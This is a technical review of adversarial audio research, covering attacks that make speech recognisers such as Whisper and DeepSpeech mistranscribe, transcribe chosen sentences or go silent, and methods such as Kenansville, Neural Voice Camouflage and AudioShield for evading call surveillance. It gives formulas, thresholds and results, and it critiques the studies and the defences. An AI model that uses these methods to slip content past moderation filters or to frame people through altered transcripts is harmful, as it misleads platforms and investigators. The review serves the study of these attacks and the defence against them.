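(The last column combines two listening tests. In the second, which covered the bottom two rows, people heard noise in only 6% of clean recordings, perhaps because the noisy ones were so obvious.)

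The masked perturbations were nearly inaudible but failed in every simulated room, and those that still worked with echoes were easy to hear. The team says its examples did not fully work through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

Later that year, *Imperio* (2019) reported audio that did make Kaldi transcribe chosen sentences when played in real rooms, including rooms unknown to the attacker and positions with no direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. Research continues, for example in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026). This work matters most for hidden commands to voice assistants, where the attacker prepares the sound in advance and nobody has to hold a conversation.

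### Whisper and its resistance to noise

The recognisers in these early experiments were trained on fairly small sets of mostly clean speech. OpenAI's Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of varied recordings and handles ordinary noise well. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether this robustness extends to deliberate perturbations. They compared Whisper models of different sizes with a SpeechBrain recogniser trained on much less data.

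| Recogniser | WER with random noise as powerful as the speech | WER with an untargeted perturbation at 1/10,000 of that power | Chosen sentence obtained | Average SNR of those successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 89% | 63% | 17 of 17 | 37 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 93% | 96% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper small | 52% | 62% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Whisper medium | 37% | 39% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
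| Whisper large | 33% | 34% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

All the Whisper models in the table are the multilingual versions. On unaltered speech, the largest had a WER of 1.6%.

Whisper small is about the size of the SpeechBrain model. It made far fewer errors in random noise but just as many under the deliberate perturbation, so training on varied recordings seems to have helped only against random noise. Random noise rarely changes the sound in the way that causes the most errors, whereas an attacker calculates that change. Larger models made fewer errors under both, but a perturbation with a ten-thousandth of the speech's power harmed Whisper large as much as random noise as powerful as the speech.

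Producing a chosen sentence was harder. Carlini and Wagner's original method had trouble with Whisper, mostly because the first piece of the transcript was difficult to change, so Olivier and Raj gave that piece extra weight in the formula. Whisper writes each piece in light of the previous ones, and the rest of the sentence probably comes more easily once the first is in place. The perturbation also had to be about 10 dB louder for the largest model than for the smallest. (A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation.)

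With only 17 recordings, the differences in success rate between the Whisper models could easily be due to chance. The paper says it counts a success only if the SNR is above 30 dB, but the average SNRs for the two largest models are below that limit. If the researchers had applied the limit strictly, the attack would have had fewer successes on these models. I think the results are good evidence that an attack can make Whisper transcribe a chosen sentence, but weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

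Whisper's language detection is easier to attack. The multilingual versions identify the language before they transcribe, and Olivier and Raj altered recordings so that the medium model identified the wrong one, which took a much shorter search. The word error rate (WER) exceeded 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in the training data, and the transcripts were a mostly meaningless mixture of the true and false languages. Transcription of English and Italian degraded less. A universal perturbation raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language tested.

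Making a recogniser transcribe nothing has also become easier. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker, and Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a universal perturbation, a 0.64-second sound, that makes the model output this marker immediately. Played before a recording, the sound stopped Whisper from transcribing anything in more than 97% of cases. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, suggests that an attack could become more robust by letting the model write a few pieces of text before it stops.

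Because OpenAI published Whisper's internals, anyone can carry out a white-box attack on an operator who uses an unmodified copy. Olivier and Raj point out that someone could slip hateful audio past a platform's filter this way, or make the filter transcribe an innocent recording as hate speech so that the platform removes it. The second use requires a targeted attack, which would also work for framing someone in a keyword-searchable archive.

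The operator can partly protect the system by adding random noise to recordings before transcription. When Olivier and Raj did this, the WER of Whisper's base model under attack fell from 80% to 21%, but its WER on unaltered speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. An agency using this defence would therefore transcribe every call less accurately to guard against the few that had been altered.

### Predicting what a speaker will say next

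The methods above that tailor a perturbation to a recording need the whole recording first. Some untargeted attacks need only the sound so far, and Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to strengthen such attacks by also predicting the words to come. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, predicts the next words. A second network uses the audio, transcript and prediction to produce a perturbation for a three-second stretch of the speech that follows.

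The paper's main result is a word error rate (WER) of 35.6% on Wav2Vec 2.0, a CTC-based recogniser with an error rate of only about 2% on clean speech. This result assumes that the perturbation starts the instant the attack system stops listening, but the system actually needs about 0.66 seconds, nearly all of it for the language model. The next table averages the paper's results over the four listening times, with no delay and with a one-second delay.

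| What the perturbation depends on | WER, no delay | WER, one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same perturbation for everyone) | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Sound heard so far | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| Sound, transcript and predicted words | 27.9% | 17.0% |
| Sound, transcript and the words actually spoken next | 17.9% | 18.1% |

With a realistic delay, the text improves the attack by only about three percentage points. Oddly, with no delay, predicted words worked much better than the real ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't depend on a correct forecast, which makes it doubtful that foresight explains the gain. The word error rate (WER) understates the damage to the perturbed speech, because the three-second perturbation covers only part of longer recordings. In recordings of 6 to 15 words, the median WER in the best configuration was 93%.

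The perturbation had 1% of the speech's power, a hundred times the share in the untargeted Whisper test above. Nobody listened to the results, so it isn't clear how noticeable the perturbation is, and the researchers did not test the system over the air. A live attack with a chosen sentence would be harder still, because it would have to replace words the speaker hasn't said yet with specific others.

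Xie's system also depends on the type of recogniser. Perturbations built for Wav2Vec 2.0 raised the WER of HuBERT, a similar model, from 2% to an average of 11%, but raised that of Whisper small only from about 4% to 4.4%. Other methods work across different types of recogniser. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters a recogniser's internal description of the speech and then synthesises new audio from it, instead of adding noise to the recording. Speech altered this way using Whisper small produced a WER of 53% on Whisper large and 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0.

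Both of these attacks are untargeted, so many different errors count as success. A perturbation can therefore transfer even if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. A targeted attack has to produce the same chosen sentence on both models, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that found such attacks unlikely to transfer between real recognisers. An attacker who doesn't know which recogniser is in use may therefore be able to spoil the transcript, but is unlikely to control its wording.

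## Evading speech recognition on telephone calls

Someone whose calls are intercepted can't inspect the recogniser, send it test recordings or wait an hour for a search to finish. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) presents an untargeted attack designed for a dissident in this position. The attack caused a recogniser to transcribe "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida, which gave the paper its title.

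The team hypothesised that recognisers rely on parts of the speech signal that people don't need to understand it. If so, a caller could remove those parts and leave the conversation intelligible. Kenansville only removes sound and requires no knowledge of the model, whereas most of the attacks in the previous section add a sound calculated to mislead one particular model. It exploits the early stage that turns sound into features. That stage varies less between recognisers than the models do, so the team expected the attack to transfer well.

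### Removing the weakest parts of a sound

The attack splits a recording into components, removes those weaker than a chosen threshold, rebuilds the sound from the rest and gives the result to a recogniser. The program raises the threshold if the transcript is still correct. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold to see whether removing less would still cause an error.

One way to split the sound is the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which describes a recording as a sum of steady waves of different frequencies. For a recording with samples x_0 to x_(N−1), the strength and timing of the k-th wave are given by

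f_k = Σ_n x_n · e^(−2πikn/N)

The magnitude of f_k is the strength of that wave. The transform is reversible, so a program can set the weak values to zero and turn the rest back into sound.

Suppose a sound has eight components with magnitudes 10, 6, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Energy is proportional to the square of the magnitude, so the total is 100 + 36 + 9 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 146.54. Removing every component below 1 eliminates half the components but only 0.54 units of energy, about 0.4% of the total. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. The removed sound is the noise in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

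| Components removed | Energy lost | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| The four below 1 | 0.4% | 24 dB |
| Those and the 1 | 1.1% | 20 dB |
| Those and the 3 | 7.2% | 11 dB |

The other way to split the sound is singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which derives its components from the recording itself. It slides a short window along the samples, stacks the overlapping pieces in a table and finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between them. The strongest patterns contain the overall shape of the sound and the weakest are mostly noise, so engineers also use SSA to clean up recordings.

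Removing one component at a time could take thousands of attempts, whereas a binary search halves the range of possible thresholds with each attempt. A one-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has about 8,000 distinct frequencies, so 13 attempts are enough to find the cut-off (2 to the power of 13 is 8,192). The team allowed at most 15. This works if a recogniser that fails at one threshold also fails at every higher one, which is usually true but not guaranteed.

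### Words, vowels and knock-on errors

Abdullah and colleagues, who published the final version of their paper in 2021, tested seven systems. Six were speech recognisers: Google's models for clean speech and for phone calls, Facebook's Wit, two versions of DeepSpeech (including Mozilla's, which Carlini and Wagner had also attacked), and CMU Sphinx, an older recogniser that makes little use of neural networks. The seventh was a Microsoft Azure service that identifies speakers.

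In the first test, the team applied the attack to recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. It measured distortion by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the original and altered samples. It set the limit for intelligible speech at the average MSE caused by GSM, the sound compression used in 2G mobile calls. The attack eventually caused errors in at least 85% of words on each of the five recognisers in this test without exceeding that limit. Google's phone model resisted the attack best, and the team suggests that training on noisy calls had partly prepared it.

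The second test used 240 recordings from TIMIT, a standard collection of spoken sentences. Twenty-four speakers from four American dialect regions each read ten sentences. The team altered one speech sound (phoneme) at a time, out of about 7,600 in total. With the DFT, changes to vowels caused errors more often than changes to consonants, and smaller changes were enough. The team suggests that because vowels are common and have a regular pattern of strong frequencies, recognisers may have learned to depend too closely on that pattern. SSA showed no difference between vowels and consonants, perhaps because each of its patterns mixes several frequencies.

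An altered phoneme lasted 31 milliseconds on average, but the errors often spread to other words. Abdullah and colleagues published samples in which "the emperor had a mean temper" became "syempre Hanuman Temple" and "don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" became "don't ask me cherimoya drag attack". Wit transcribed a sentence about a dark suit and greasy wash water as the single word "nope".

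The team measured this effect by comparing the words in the transcripts before and after the change, with a score of 1 for identical sets of words and 0 for no words in common. Wit averaged 0.36 and Google's clean-speech model 0.78. The team concludes that one altered sound makes Wit get seven of the next ten words wrong, and Google's model two. But Wit could also average about 0.36 if it got nearly two thirds of the sentences completely wrong and transcribed the rest normally, and outputs like "nope" suggest that it sometimes got whole sentences wrong. Under this explanation, a keyword search would still work on the sentences Wit transcribed normally.

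The 2019 preprint also examined how the altered sound affected different layers of one of the DeepSpeech models. The effect was largest in the early layers, which extract features, and much smaller in the later layers that combine information over time. This fits the hypothesis, but the team left the analysis out of the published version.

### The cellular test and the time available

Abdullah and colleagues took altered words that had already fooled a recogniser, sent them over a mobile network to an iPhone, recorded them there and had the recognisers transcribe them again. Many still caused errors, and those made with the DFT generally did so more often than those made with SSA. The exact rates appear only in a chart. The team gives no figures for unaltered words sent over the same route, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the network would have caused anyway.

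The researchers describe the attack as near real-time but didn't measure its speed. They cite a finding by others that an Android phone can compute a DFT of 4,096 samples in about half a millisecond. A phone line carrying 8,000 samples a second takes about half a second to deliver those samples, and the calculation can't start until they have all arrived. Shorter blocks would reduce the delay but separate the frequencies less finely. Altering only vowels requires less sound at a time, but the software must first find the vowels. The researchers say others have studied this problem and leave it to future work.

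### Whether the other person still understands

Researchers altered parts of a recorded conversation of about a minute and played it over the phone to 61 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The participants typed out what they heard without being told about the alterations. A speech recogniser transcribed one altered passage, "How's work going?", as "posmothdro". On average, people transcribed 98% of the normal passages and 90% of the altered ones correctly.

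The difference had a p-value of 0.024, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2.4% of the time if the alteration made no difference. The team had chosen a strict cut-off of 0.01 in advance, so it judged the result not significant and concluded that the alteration did not hinder understanding. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the same data would have led to the opposite conclusion.

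The published statistics imply that five people got the normal passage right and the altered one wrong, and that nobody did the reverse. With so few cases, the true drop in accuracy could be from about 1 to 15 percentage points. The study therefore doesn't show that the alteration is harmless. Even a 15-point drop might be acceptable in a conversation, though, because people can ask for something to be repeated. A more serious limitation is that most of the recording was unaltered. Listeners can often guess an unclear phrase from the clear speech around it, which would be harder if the whole call were altered.

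### Hiding who is speaking

Surveillance software may also identify a caller by voice. To test their attack on speaker identification, Abdullah and colleagues trained the Azure service on seven sentences from each of 20 TIMIT speakers, then altered one phoneme in each of the three remaining sentences per speaker. The attack succeeded if the service named a different speaker than it had for the original sentence. SSA worked better than the DFT, and vowels were again the most vulnerable sounds.

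The paper's abstract gives misidentification rates "as high as 100%", but the chart scale for this experiment ends at 30%. The team advises altering about one phoneme in every 33 for a high chance of success. A TIMIT sentence contains about 32 phonemes, so the experiment already altered phonemes at roughly that rate.

An agency would usually have more than one sentence from a call. If the service misidentified the speaker in 30% of sentences, with each error independent of the others, the wrong answers would outnumber the right ones in only about 10% of nine-sentence calls. Even then, the wrong answers would probably be spread over several people, so the caller's real name could still come up most often.

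### Detecting the attack and training against it

Evasion is much less useful to a dissident if it draws attention to the call. At the time, the only detector designed specifically for adversarial audio was one Yang and colleagues published in 2018. It uses what they called temporal dependency, the way each part of a transcript depends on the sound around it. The detector transcribes the whole recording and, separately, its first half. With normal speech, the transcript of the first half matches the first half of the full transcript. A perturbation that plants a chosen sentence usually works only when intact, so cutting the recording in half changes the transcript.

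This detector failed against Kenansville. The team tested it on 266 altered recordings and 534 normal ones and got an AUC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. Its inventors had reported 0.936 for other attacks. The detector probably failed because Kenansville removes weak components throughout the recording, so the system mistranscribes the first half in much the same way with or without the second.

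However, a fifth of the altered recordings produced no transcript, and the team left these out of the calculation. An agency could easily find such calls by looking for recordings that contain speech but have an empty transcript. It could also look for the gaps the attack leaves in the frequency spectrum. Abdullah and colleagues think distortion on the phone network would hide many of these gaps, but they don't rule out this kind of detection.

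They also tried training small models, which recognise ten keywords, to resist the attack. As they removed more of the sound from the training recordings, the models became less sensitive to the attack, but their accuracy on normal speech fell from 85% to 79% with the least sound removed and to 38% with the most. The team calls this a preliminary test and warns against drawing general conclusions from it. They also seem to have trained the models only on altered speech, whereas adversarial training normally uses both altered and normal speech, and this may explain much of the lost accuracy.

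### What mean squared error leaves out

The main results rely on MSE, which is a poor measure of what people can understand. Shifting a recording by a thousandth of a second makes no audible difference but can produce a large MSE. GSM compression also changes the waveform considerably while preserving the words. The team treats the GSM limit as conservative because people can understand speech with a higher MSE. But speech with a lower MSE may be unintelligible.

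A quiet consonant such as "f" has much less energy than the vowel next to it. If an attack removes the weakest components using a threshold set for the whole word, it may remove most of the consonant while barely changing the mean squared error (MSE). The listener then has to guess whether the word was "fin" or "thin".

The team used a better measure for some cruder attacks, an automated speech-quality score from 1 (bad) to 5 (high). White noise fooled Google's recogniser on only 35% of 100 words and reduced the quality score to 1.06. Deleting short pieces of sound fooled it on up to 71%, with a quality score of 1.7. The paper has no such score for Kenansville, so it can't be compared with the cruder attacks on this scale.

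### How well the attack transfers

A dissident can't run the binary search on the agency's recogniser. The idea is to run it on a recogniser that the caller can use and rely on the attack transferring to the agency's. The published version presents this as a "zero-query" attack, while the preprint emphasised that the attack needed no more than 15 queries. No new experiment supports the "zero-query" claim. The transfer figures and the results of the listening study, the detector test and the training test are the same in both versions.

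The next table gives those figures for SSA. Each is the estimated chance that a word altered to fool the recogniser on the left would also fool the one at the top.

| Built on | Google, phone | Google, clean speech | Wit | Sphinx | DeepSpeech (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, phone | – | 78% | 83% | 42% | 87% |
| Google, clean speech | 13% | – | 65% | 22% | 70% |
| Wit | 6% | 10% | – | 14% | 52% |
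| Sphinx | 21% | 74% | 81% | – | 80% |
| DeepSpeech (Mozilla) | 3% | 7% | 31% | 12% | – |

These are estimates based on distortion, because the team didn't give the words altered for one recogniser to another. It first calculated the average MSE needed to fool each recogniser. It then counted how many of the words built on recogniser f had at least the average MSE for recogniser g:

P(f → g) = share of words built on f with MSE ≥ average MSE for g

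For a single recogniser, this formula would probably give a result of around half, since only some of its words can be above their own average. The correct answer is 100%, because every one of those words fools that recogniser. The formula can therefore be very inaccurate, and it also does not account for the fact that two recognisers may depend on different components.

Even if the estimates are right, they don't support the published claim that the attack can fool any model "with high confidence". An agency that monitors calls would probably use a recogniser trained on phone speech, and attacks built on the other models have an estimated success rate of only 3% to 21% against Google's phone model. The caller could build the attack on the phone model itself, because Google sells access to it, but the lowest estimate is still only 42%. At that rate, the recogniser would probably still catch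 a listed word that the caller repeats.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) later measured transfer directly in *Attacks as Defenses*. They wanted to use such attacks for audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They altered 1,000 recordings to fool DeepSpeech, sent them to three commercial recognisers and counted the differences in speech sounds between each transcript and the original words.

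| Attack built on DeepSpeech | Google | IBM | Wit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 2.6 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
| A second white-box attack | 13.6 | 24.5 | 19.8 |
| Kenansville | 49.3 | 49.8 | 48.4 |

Kenansville caused far more errors than the two attacks designed for a particular model. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier estimates, which suggested that recordings made using DeepSpeech would rarely fool Google. But the table doesn't show how much each attack distorted the sound, so Kenansville may have done better partly because it removed more of the sound.

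### Adding noise to undo the attack

The same study found a simple countermeasure, which is to add a little white noise to the audio. Kenansville leaves some frequencies empty, and the researchers thought recognisers failed because their training data contained no such gaps. The noise fills them. In a test with 560 recordings of letters, digits and single words, Kenansville made Google's recogniser fail on more than 90% before the distortion reached the GSM limit, but on only about 50% when the defender added noise. Results were similar for Azure and IBM, but not for Wit.

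This probably overstates how much noise would help an agency. The researchers tried 230 noisy versions of each recording and counted the attack as successful only if every version produced an empty transcript. An agency would have to choose among many conflicting transcripts without knowing which was right, whereas a program solving a CAPTCHA can submit several answers and find out which is correct. For a keyword search, though, the agency could search all the transcripts and accept more false alarms.

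The team then developed a new attack, Yeehaw Junction, which also limits the strongest frequencies and allows for added noise. Its samples transferred between the four commercial recognisers in 31% to 97% of cases. But the altered sound is so distinctive that the owner of a recogniser could detect it 99.99% of the time. This helps a CAPTCHA expose people who use the recogniser to cheat, but it would make the method dangerous for a dissident.

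### Retests on newer recognisers

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, independently tested the DFT version on seven newer recognisers, including three versions of Wav2Vec 2.0. They used full sentences from clearly recorded audiobooks. Removing less than about 1% of the energy (an SNR above 20 dB) had no significant effect on the word error rate, and people could easily hear the change when the attack removed more. The threshold that discarded 0.4% of the energy in the eight-component example would therefore probably have failed.

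*DistriBlock* (2023), a later study of detection methods, had similar results. It tested Kenansville at SNR settings of 10, 15 and 25 dB, and only the strongest setting, 10 dB, which removes roughly a tenth of the energy, was a real threat to the recognisers.

The retests differ from the original experiment in ways that may explain part of the gap. An isolated word gives the recogniser no context, and the original test counted any error in it as a success. Olivier and Raj also noticed that the original team's sample recordings were of lower quality than theirs, and suggest that Kenansville works best on speech that is already hard to recognise. Speech on phone calls is often hard to recognise, so the attack could be more effective on a poor line than it was in these retests.

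There seems to be no published test of Kenansville on recognisers from 2025 or 2026. I suspect it works less well on them. Music and video formats such as MP3 also discard weak components, so the internet audio used to train many models contains many recordings with similar gaps. Whisper's good performance in ordinary noise also suggests that such training helps against changes not tailored to the particular model.

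### Using it on a real call

The attack requires software between the microphone and the phone network. A prisoner using the prison's own telephone can't install any, though the person at the other end might be able to. Each person can alter only their own voice, so a listed word spoken by the other could still flag the call. Universal perturbations for internet calls, such as the one in *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), don't require a new search for each utterance but still need software on the speaker's device.

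Kenansville would work as well for a person planning a crime over a monitored line as for a dissident. An agency that has stored either person's call can later add noise to the recording and transcribe it again.

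## Protecting live conversations from automated transcription

A perturbation can protect a live conversation only if it reaches the recogniser together with the words it is meant to disguise. The most effective perturbations are fitted to one stretch of sound, but software can't calculate them until it has recorded that stretch, and by then the speaker is saying something else.

In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2022) measured how much a standard white-box attack weakens when it can't use the whole recording in advance. They tested it on a version of DeepSpeech that had a word error rate (WER) of 11.3% on unaltered speech. With the whole recording available, the attack raised the WER to 100.9%. When they calculated the perturbation from what the speaker had already said and added it to what came next, the WER reached only 20.5%. Even that test ignored the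 calculation time, which was at least three seconds for every two seconds of speech.

The difficulty also depends on where the eavesdropper listens. On a phone or internet call, a device between the speaker and the network can delay the speech while processing it. Engineers generally try to keep the one-way delay on a call below about 150 milliseconds and treat 400 as the upper limit, because longer delays make people talk over each other. A hidden microphone in the room picks up the voice directly, so the speaker can't delay the speech and can only add sound at the right moment.

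### A perturbation prepared in advance

The simplest solution is to finish the calculation before the conversation starts. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, did this for Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Jin and colleagues credit them with the first untargeted universal perturbation for speech recognition. No single sound can suit every sentence perfectly, so the aim is to find one that works on as many recordings as possible:

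maximise E_x[success(x, δ)], with no sample of δ larger than ε

E_x is the expected value, or average, over all the speech recordings x that the perturbation δ might be added to. Success(x, δ) is 1 if adding δ spoils the transcript of x and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the share of recordings that δ protects. The limit ε controls how loud δ can be.

Nobody can compute this average over everything people might say, so the team used a sample of 5,000 recordings. A program went through them one at a time and skipped any whose transcript the current δ already spoiled. For the others, it searched for the smallest addition to δ that would spoil the transcript. Whenever δ became too loud, the program trimmed it.

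The finished perturbation, which peaked at about 2.5% of the speech's amplitude, succeeded on 89% of recordings that the program hadn't used. Random noise with the same limit on its size did much less damage. The same perturbation succeeded on only 42% of recordings when tested on a second recogniser, built on a network called WaveNet. A slightly louder perturbation raised this to 63%.

### What "protection success" measures

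Neekhara's team counted a recording as a success if the character error rate (CER) was above 50%. The CER works like the WER but counts wrong, missing and extra characters instead of words. Jin and colleagues use almost the same threshold and call the share of recordings that reach it the protection success rate. The threshold is meant to ensure that nobody can work out the original sentence from a transcript with that many errors, but it doesn't guarantee this.

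Suppose someone says "I will bring the money to the station tonight" and the recogniser outputs only "station tonight". It has dropped 30 of the 45 characters, for a CER of 67%, and seven of the nine words, for a WER of 78%. The sentence counts as protected by this definition, yet the transcript still shows the place and the time. Conversely, a transcript with a very low error rate can lack the one word that matters, as with "moon" and "noon" earlier.

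An example from Jin's tests shows both effects. "I decided it is going to be William" was transcribed as "no I have it is going to be all you". The transcript had five consecutive words right but missed the name, the only part an investigator would want.

The success rate is also measured per clip, and most clips are one sentence long. If a method protects 80% of sentences and a call contains 100, the eavesdropper gets about 20 sentences transcribed with fewer than half the characters wrong. A single revealing sentence may be enough for the eavesdropper, so the speaker has to hide all of them.

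### Hiding the topic of a call

In *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020) simulated an eavesdropper who transcribed a call with DeepSpeech, then passed the transcript to TextRazor. This commercial service lists a text's topics and gives each a confidence score from 0 to 1. A call counted as private only if none of its original topics appeared in that list with a score above a chosen threshold.

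Neekhara's perturbation had a fixed length of about nine seconds. Mathov's team made a three-second one that could repeat throughout a call. They included the repetition in the search so that the sound would work wherever it fell in a sentence. The user could also adjust its volume during the call by multiplying it by a constant. The search required full knowledge of DeepSpeech, which the team assumed the user would have.

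The researchers assumed that the eavesdropper had also infected the speaker's computer. Encryption doesn't help in that case, because the spyware records the sound before the calling program encrypts it. Adding the perturbation in software would fail for the same reason. The researchers therefore built an external microphone with a small processor that added the perturbation before the sound entered the computer.

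The researchers played 60 recorded debate speeches by ten people into this microphone and sent them over Skype. The perturbation had about 2% of the speech's power. The table shows the number of speeches that revealed a topic, calculated from the paper's percentages for each speaker.

| Where the eavesdropper listened | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's computer | 4 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
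| Listener's computer, after Skype | 12 of 60 | 21 of 60 |

Skype compresses sound by discarding some of it, and the team suspects that this removed part of the perturbation. Zoom, Slack and Google Meet gave similar results, with about 20% of speeches revealing a topic at the higher threshold. The researchers expect a real agency to use a threshold of at least 0.98 to avoid too many false alarms, which would help the speaker. But an agency that already suspects someone could lower the threshold for that person's calls.

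Results varied widely between speakers, which the averages don't show. At the higher threshold, the system found a topic in five of one man's eight speeches but in none of the 17 by three other speakers. The speeches shorter than 220 seconds appeared to stay private, while longer ones tended to reveal more. Many phone calls last longer than that. Debate speeches stay on one subject and name it repeatedly, so a rambling chat between friends might be easier to hide.

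Random noise did surprisingly well compared with the calculated perturbation. On Google Meet, 23% of the ten strongest topics survived the perturbation, while 30% to 35% survived two kinds of random noise. Random noise therefore hid about two thirds of the topics, and the perturbation hid only about 10 percentage points more. The random noise was slightly louder on that service, which gave it a small advantage.

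The paper reports no listening test. It assumes that the person at the other end will put up with some audible noise in exchange for privacy.

Mathov and colleagues also found a simple countermeasure. The perturbation keeps playing when nobody is talking, so an eavesdropper can record it during a pause and use ordinary noise cancellation to remove most of its effect from the rest of the call. They suggest playing it only during speech, so that the eavesdropper would not get a sample without speech over it.

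That may not be enough, because the sound still repeats. If an eavesdropper cut a five-minute call into 100 three-second pieces and averaged them, the speech would shrink to about a hundredth of its power because it differs from piece to piece. The perturbation is the same in every piece, so it would keep its full strength and end up nearly twice as powerful as the remaining speech. The eavesdropper could then subtract it from the whole call. Compression and pauses would make this estimate less exact, and the team didn't test it. The team recommends giving every device its own perturbation, so that an eavesdropper who identifies one can't remove them all.

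### Forecasting the right disturbance

Chiquier and colleagues wanted a disturbance that keeps changing, which is harder to subtract. Their system, Neural Voice Camouflage, uses the last two seconds of speech to generate half a second of sound, which a loudspeaker in the room plays half a second later. The neural network needs about 14 milliseconds of that delay, and the rest allows for recording and playback.

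The system does not try to guess the speaker's next words. Many sentences could follow, so the network learns to produce one sound that would disrupt as many of them as possible. In training, the researchers adjusted the network g to

maximise E[loss(f(x_t + g(x_(t−Δ))), y_t)]

where x_t is the speech up to time t, y_t is its correct transcript, f is the recogniser, and a high loss means a bad transcript. The important part is x_(t−Δ). The network receives only the speech up to Δ seconds earlier, so it can't do well in training unless its output suits speech it hasn't heard. Here Δ is one second, made up of the half-second delay and the half-second length of the sound.

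The table compares the camouflage with other disturbances on about the same kind of speech. The researchers trained the camouflage on DeepSpeech, without access to Wav2Vec 2.0. They calculated the two tailored perturbations separately for each recogniser, with full knowledge of that recogniser.

| Disturbance | Peak amplitude relative to speech | WER, DeepSpeech | WER, Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
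| None | – | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| White noise | 0.8% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Loud white noise | 10% | 47.1% | 70.3% |
| Tailored to speech already over | 0.8% | 20.5% | 44.4% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 0.8% | 80.2% | 28.0% |
| Tailored to the whole recording | 0.8% | 100.9% | 94.5% |

Against DeepSpeech, the forecast recovers most of the protection lost to the timing problem. Wav2Vec 2.0 still got nearly three quarters of the words right, and a person who doesn't know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses should expect a result closer to this one. Xie's team later tried to improve this approach by predicting the speaker's next words, but the gain was small with a realistic delay.

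The network responds to the individual speaker. When the researchers played camouflage made for one recording over a different one, the word error rate on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. This is still well above 11.3%, so part of the effect works on any speech, as a universal perturbation does.

The researchers describe the sound as similar to a quiet air conditioner. They report that people made only 4% more errors when transcribing speech with the camouflage than without it, but don't say how many people took part. The voice travels through the air as usual, so the conversation has no added delay, but the first two and a half seconds are unprotected.

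Common words such as "the" and "they" were the hardest to disrupt, but they carry little information. Longer words were easier to disrupt. The recogniser almost never transcribed "remembered" correctly but still transcribed "held" correctly. This would be a drawback for someone worried about a keyword list, because many sensitive words, such as "gun" or "bomb", are short.

The test in real rooms consists of a few examples from two places. In one example, the transcript of an invitation to see some art and then go to a restaurant contained "do you want to go" intact, followed by fragments of "see some art this week" and a mangled "restaurant". Software would struggle to find a keyword such as "restaurant", but a person reading the transcript could probably guess the plan.

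Chiquier and colleagues tested two defences against the camouflage. The first, a program that removes noise before transcription, eliminated even the loud white noise almost completely, bringing the WER back to 12.2%. The researchers then retrained the camouflage to get past this program, and the WER reached 47.0%. The second defence, adversarial training of the recogniser, left the WER at 52.5% and raised the error rate on unaltered speech from 11.3% to 18.7%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team also retrained the camouflage for this second test. In the noise-removal test, at least, the speaker knew the eavesdropper's defence and could adapt to it. On a real call, the eavesdropper would more likely be the one who knew the speaker's camouflage and adapted to it.

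### AudioShield and the inside of a voice model

The methods so far add a sound to the speech, and the listener hears it as noise. Jin's team took a different approach with AudioShield. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder turns speech into a compact internal description and a decoder turns the description back into sound. AudioShield changes the description in between:

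x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + δ)

Here x is the original speech and x′ is what the listener gets. Because the decoder has learned to produce voices, a small change to the description tends to produce slightly odd speech rather than speech with a hiss over it. The perturbation δ is universal, so it is found in advance, and the program only has to run the two networks during a call.

The team searched for a perturbation, δ, that would make DeepSpeech 2, a recogniser it controlled, transcribe most recordings as a fixed command, such as "open the door". It also pushed δ to resemble the recogniser's internal description of a voice saying that command, in order to find features of speech that any recogniser responds to rather than just quirks of DeepSpeech 2. The command hardly ever needs to appear in other recognisers' transcripts, because any sufficiently wrong transcript counts as success.

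Jin and colleagues tested AudioShield and their own version of Neekhara's perturbation on 2,000 short recordings. Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba sell their speech recognisers as cloud services. Qwen-Audio and MooER combine speech recognition with a large language model.

| Recogniser | Neekhara's method | AudioShield |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 91% |
| Amazon | 32% | 78% |
| iFlytek | 75% | 80% |
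| Alibaba | 58% | 81% |
| Qwen-Audio | 45% | 77% |
| MooER | 39% | 80% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 24% | 85% |

The figures are protection success rates. AudioShield did better on every recogniser, and its results varied much less, which matters because speakers can't choose the eavesdropper's software. Its word error rate ranged from 83% to 99%, so most words were wrong even by the stricter standard of keyword searches.

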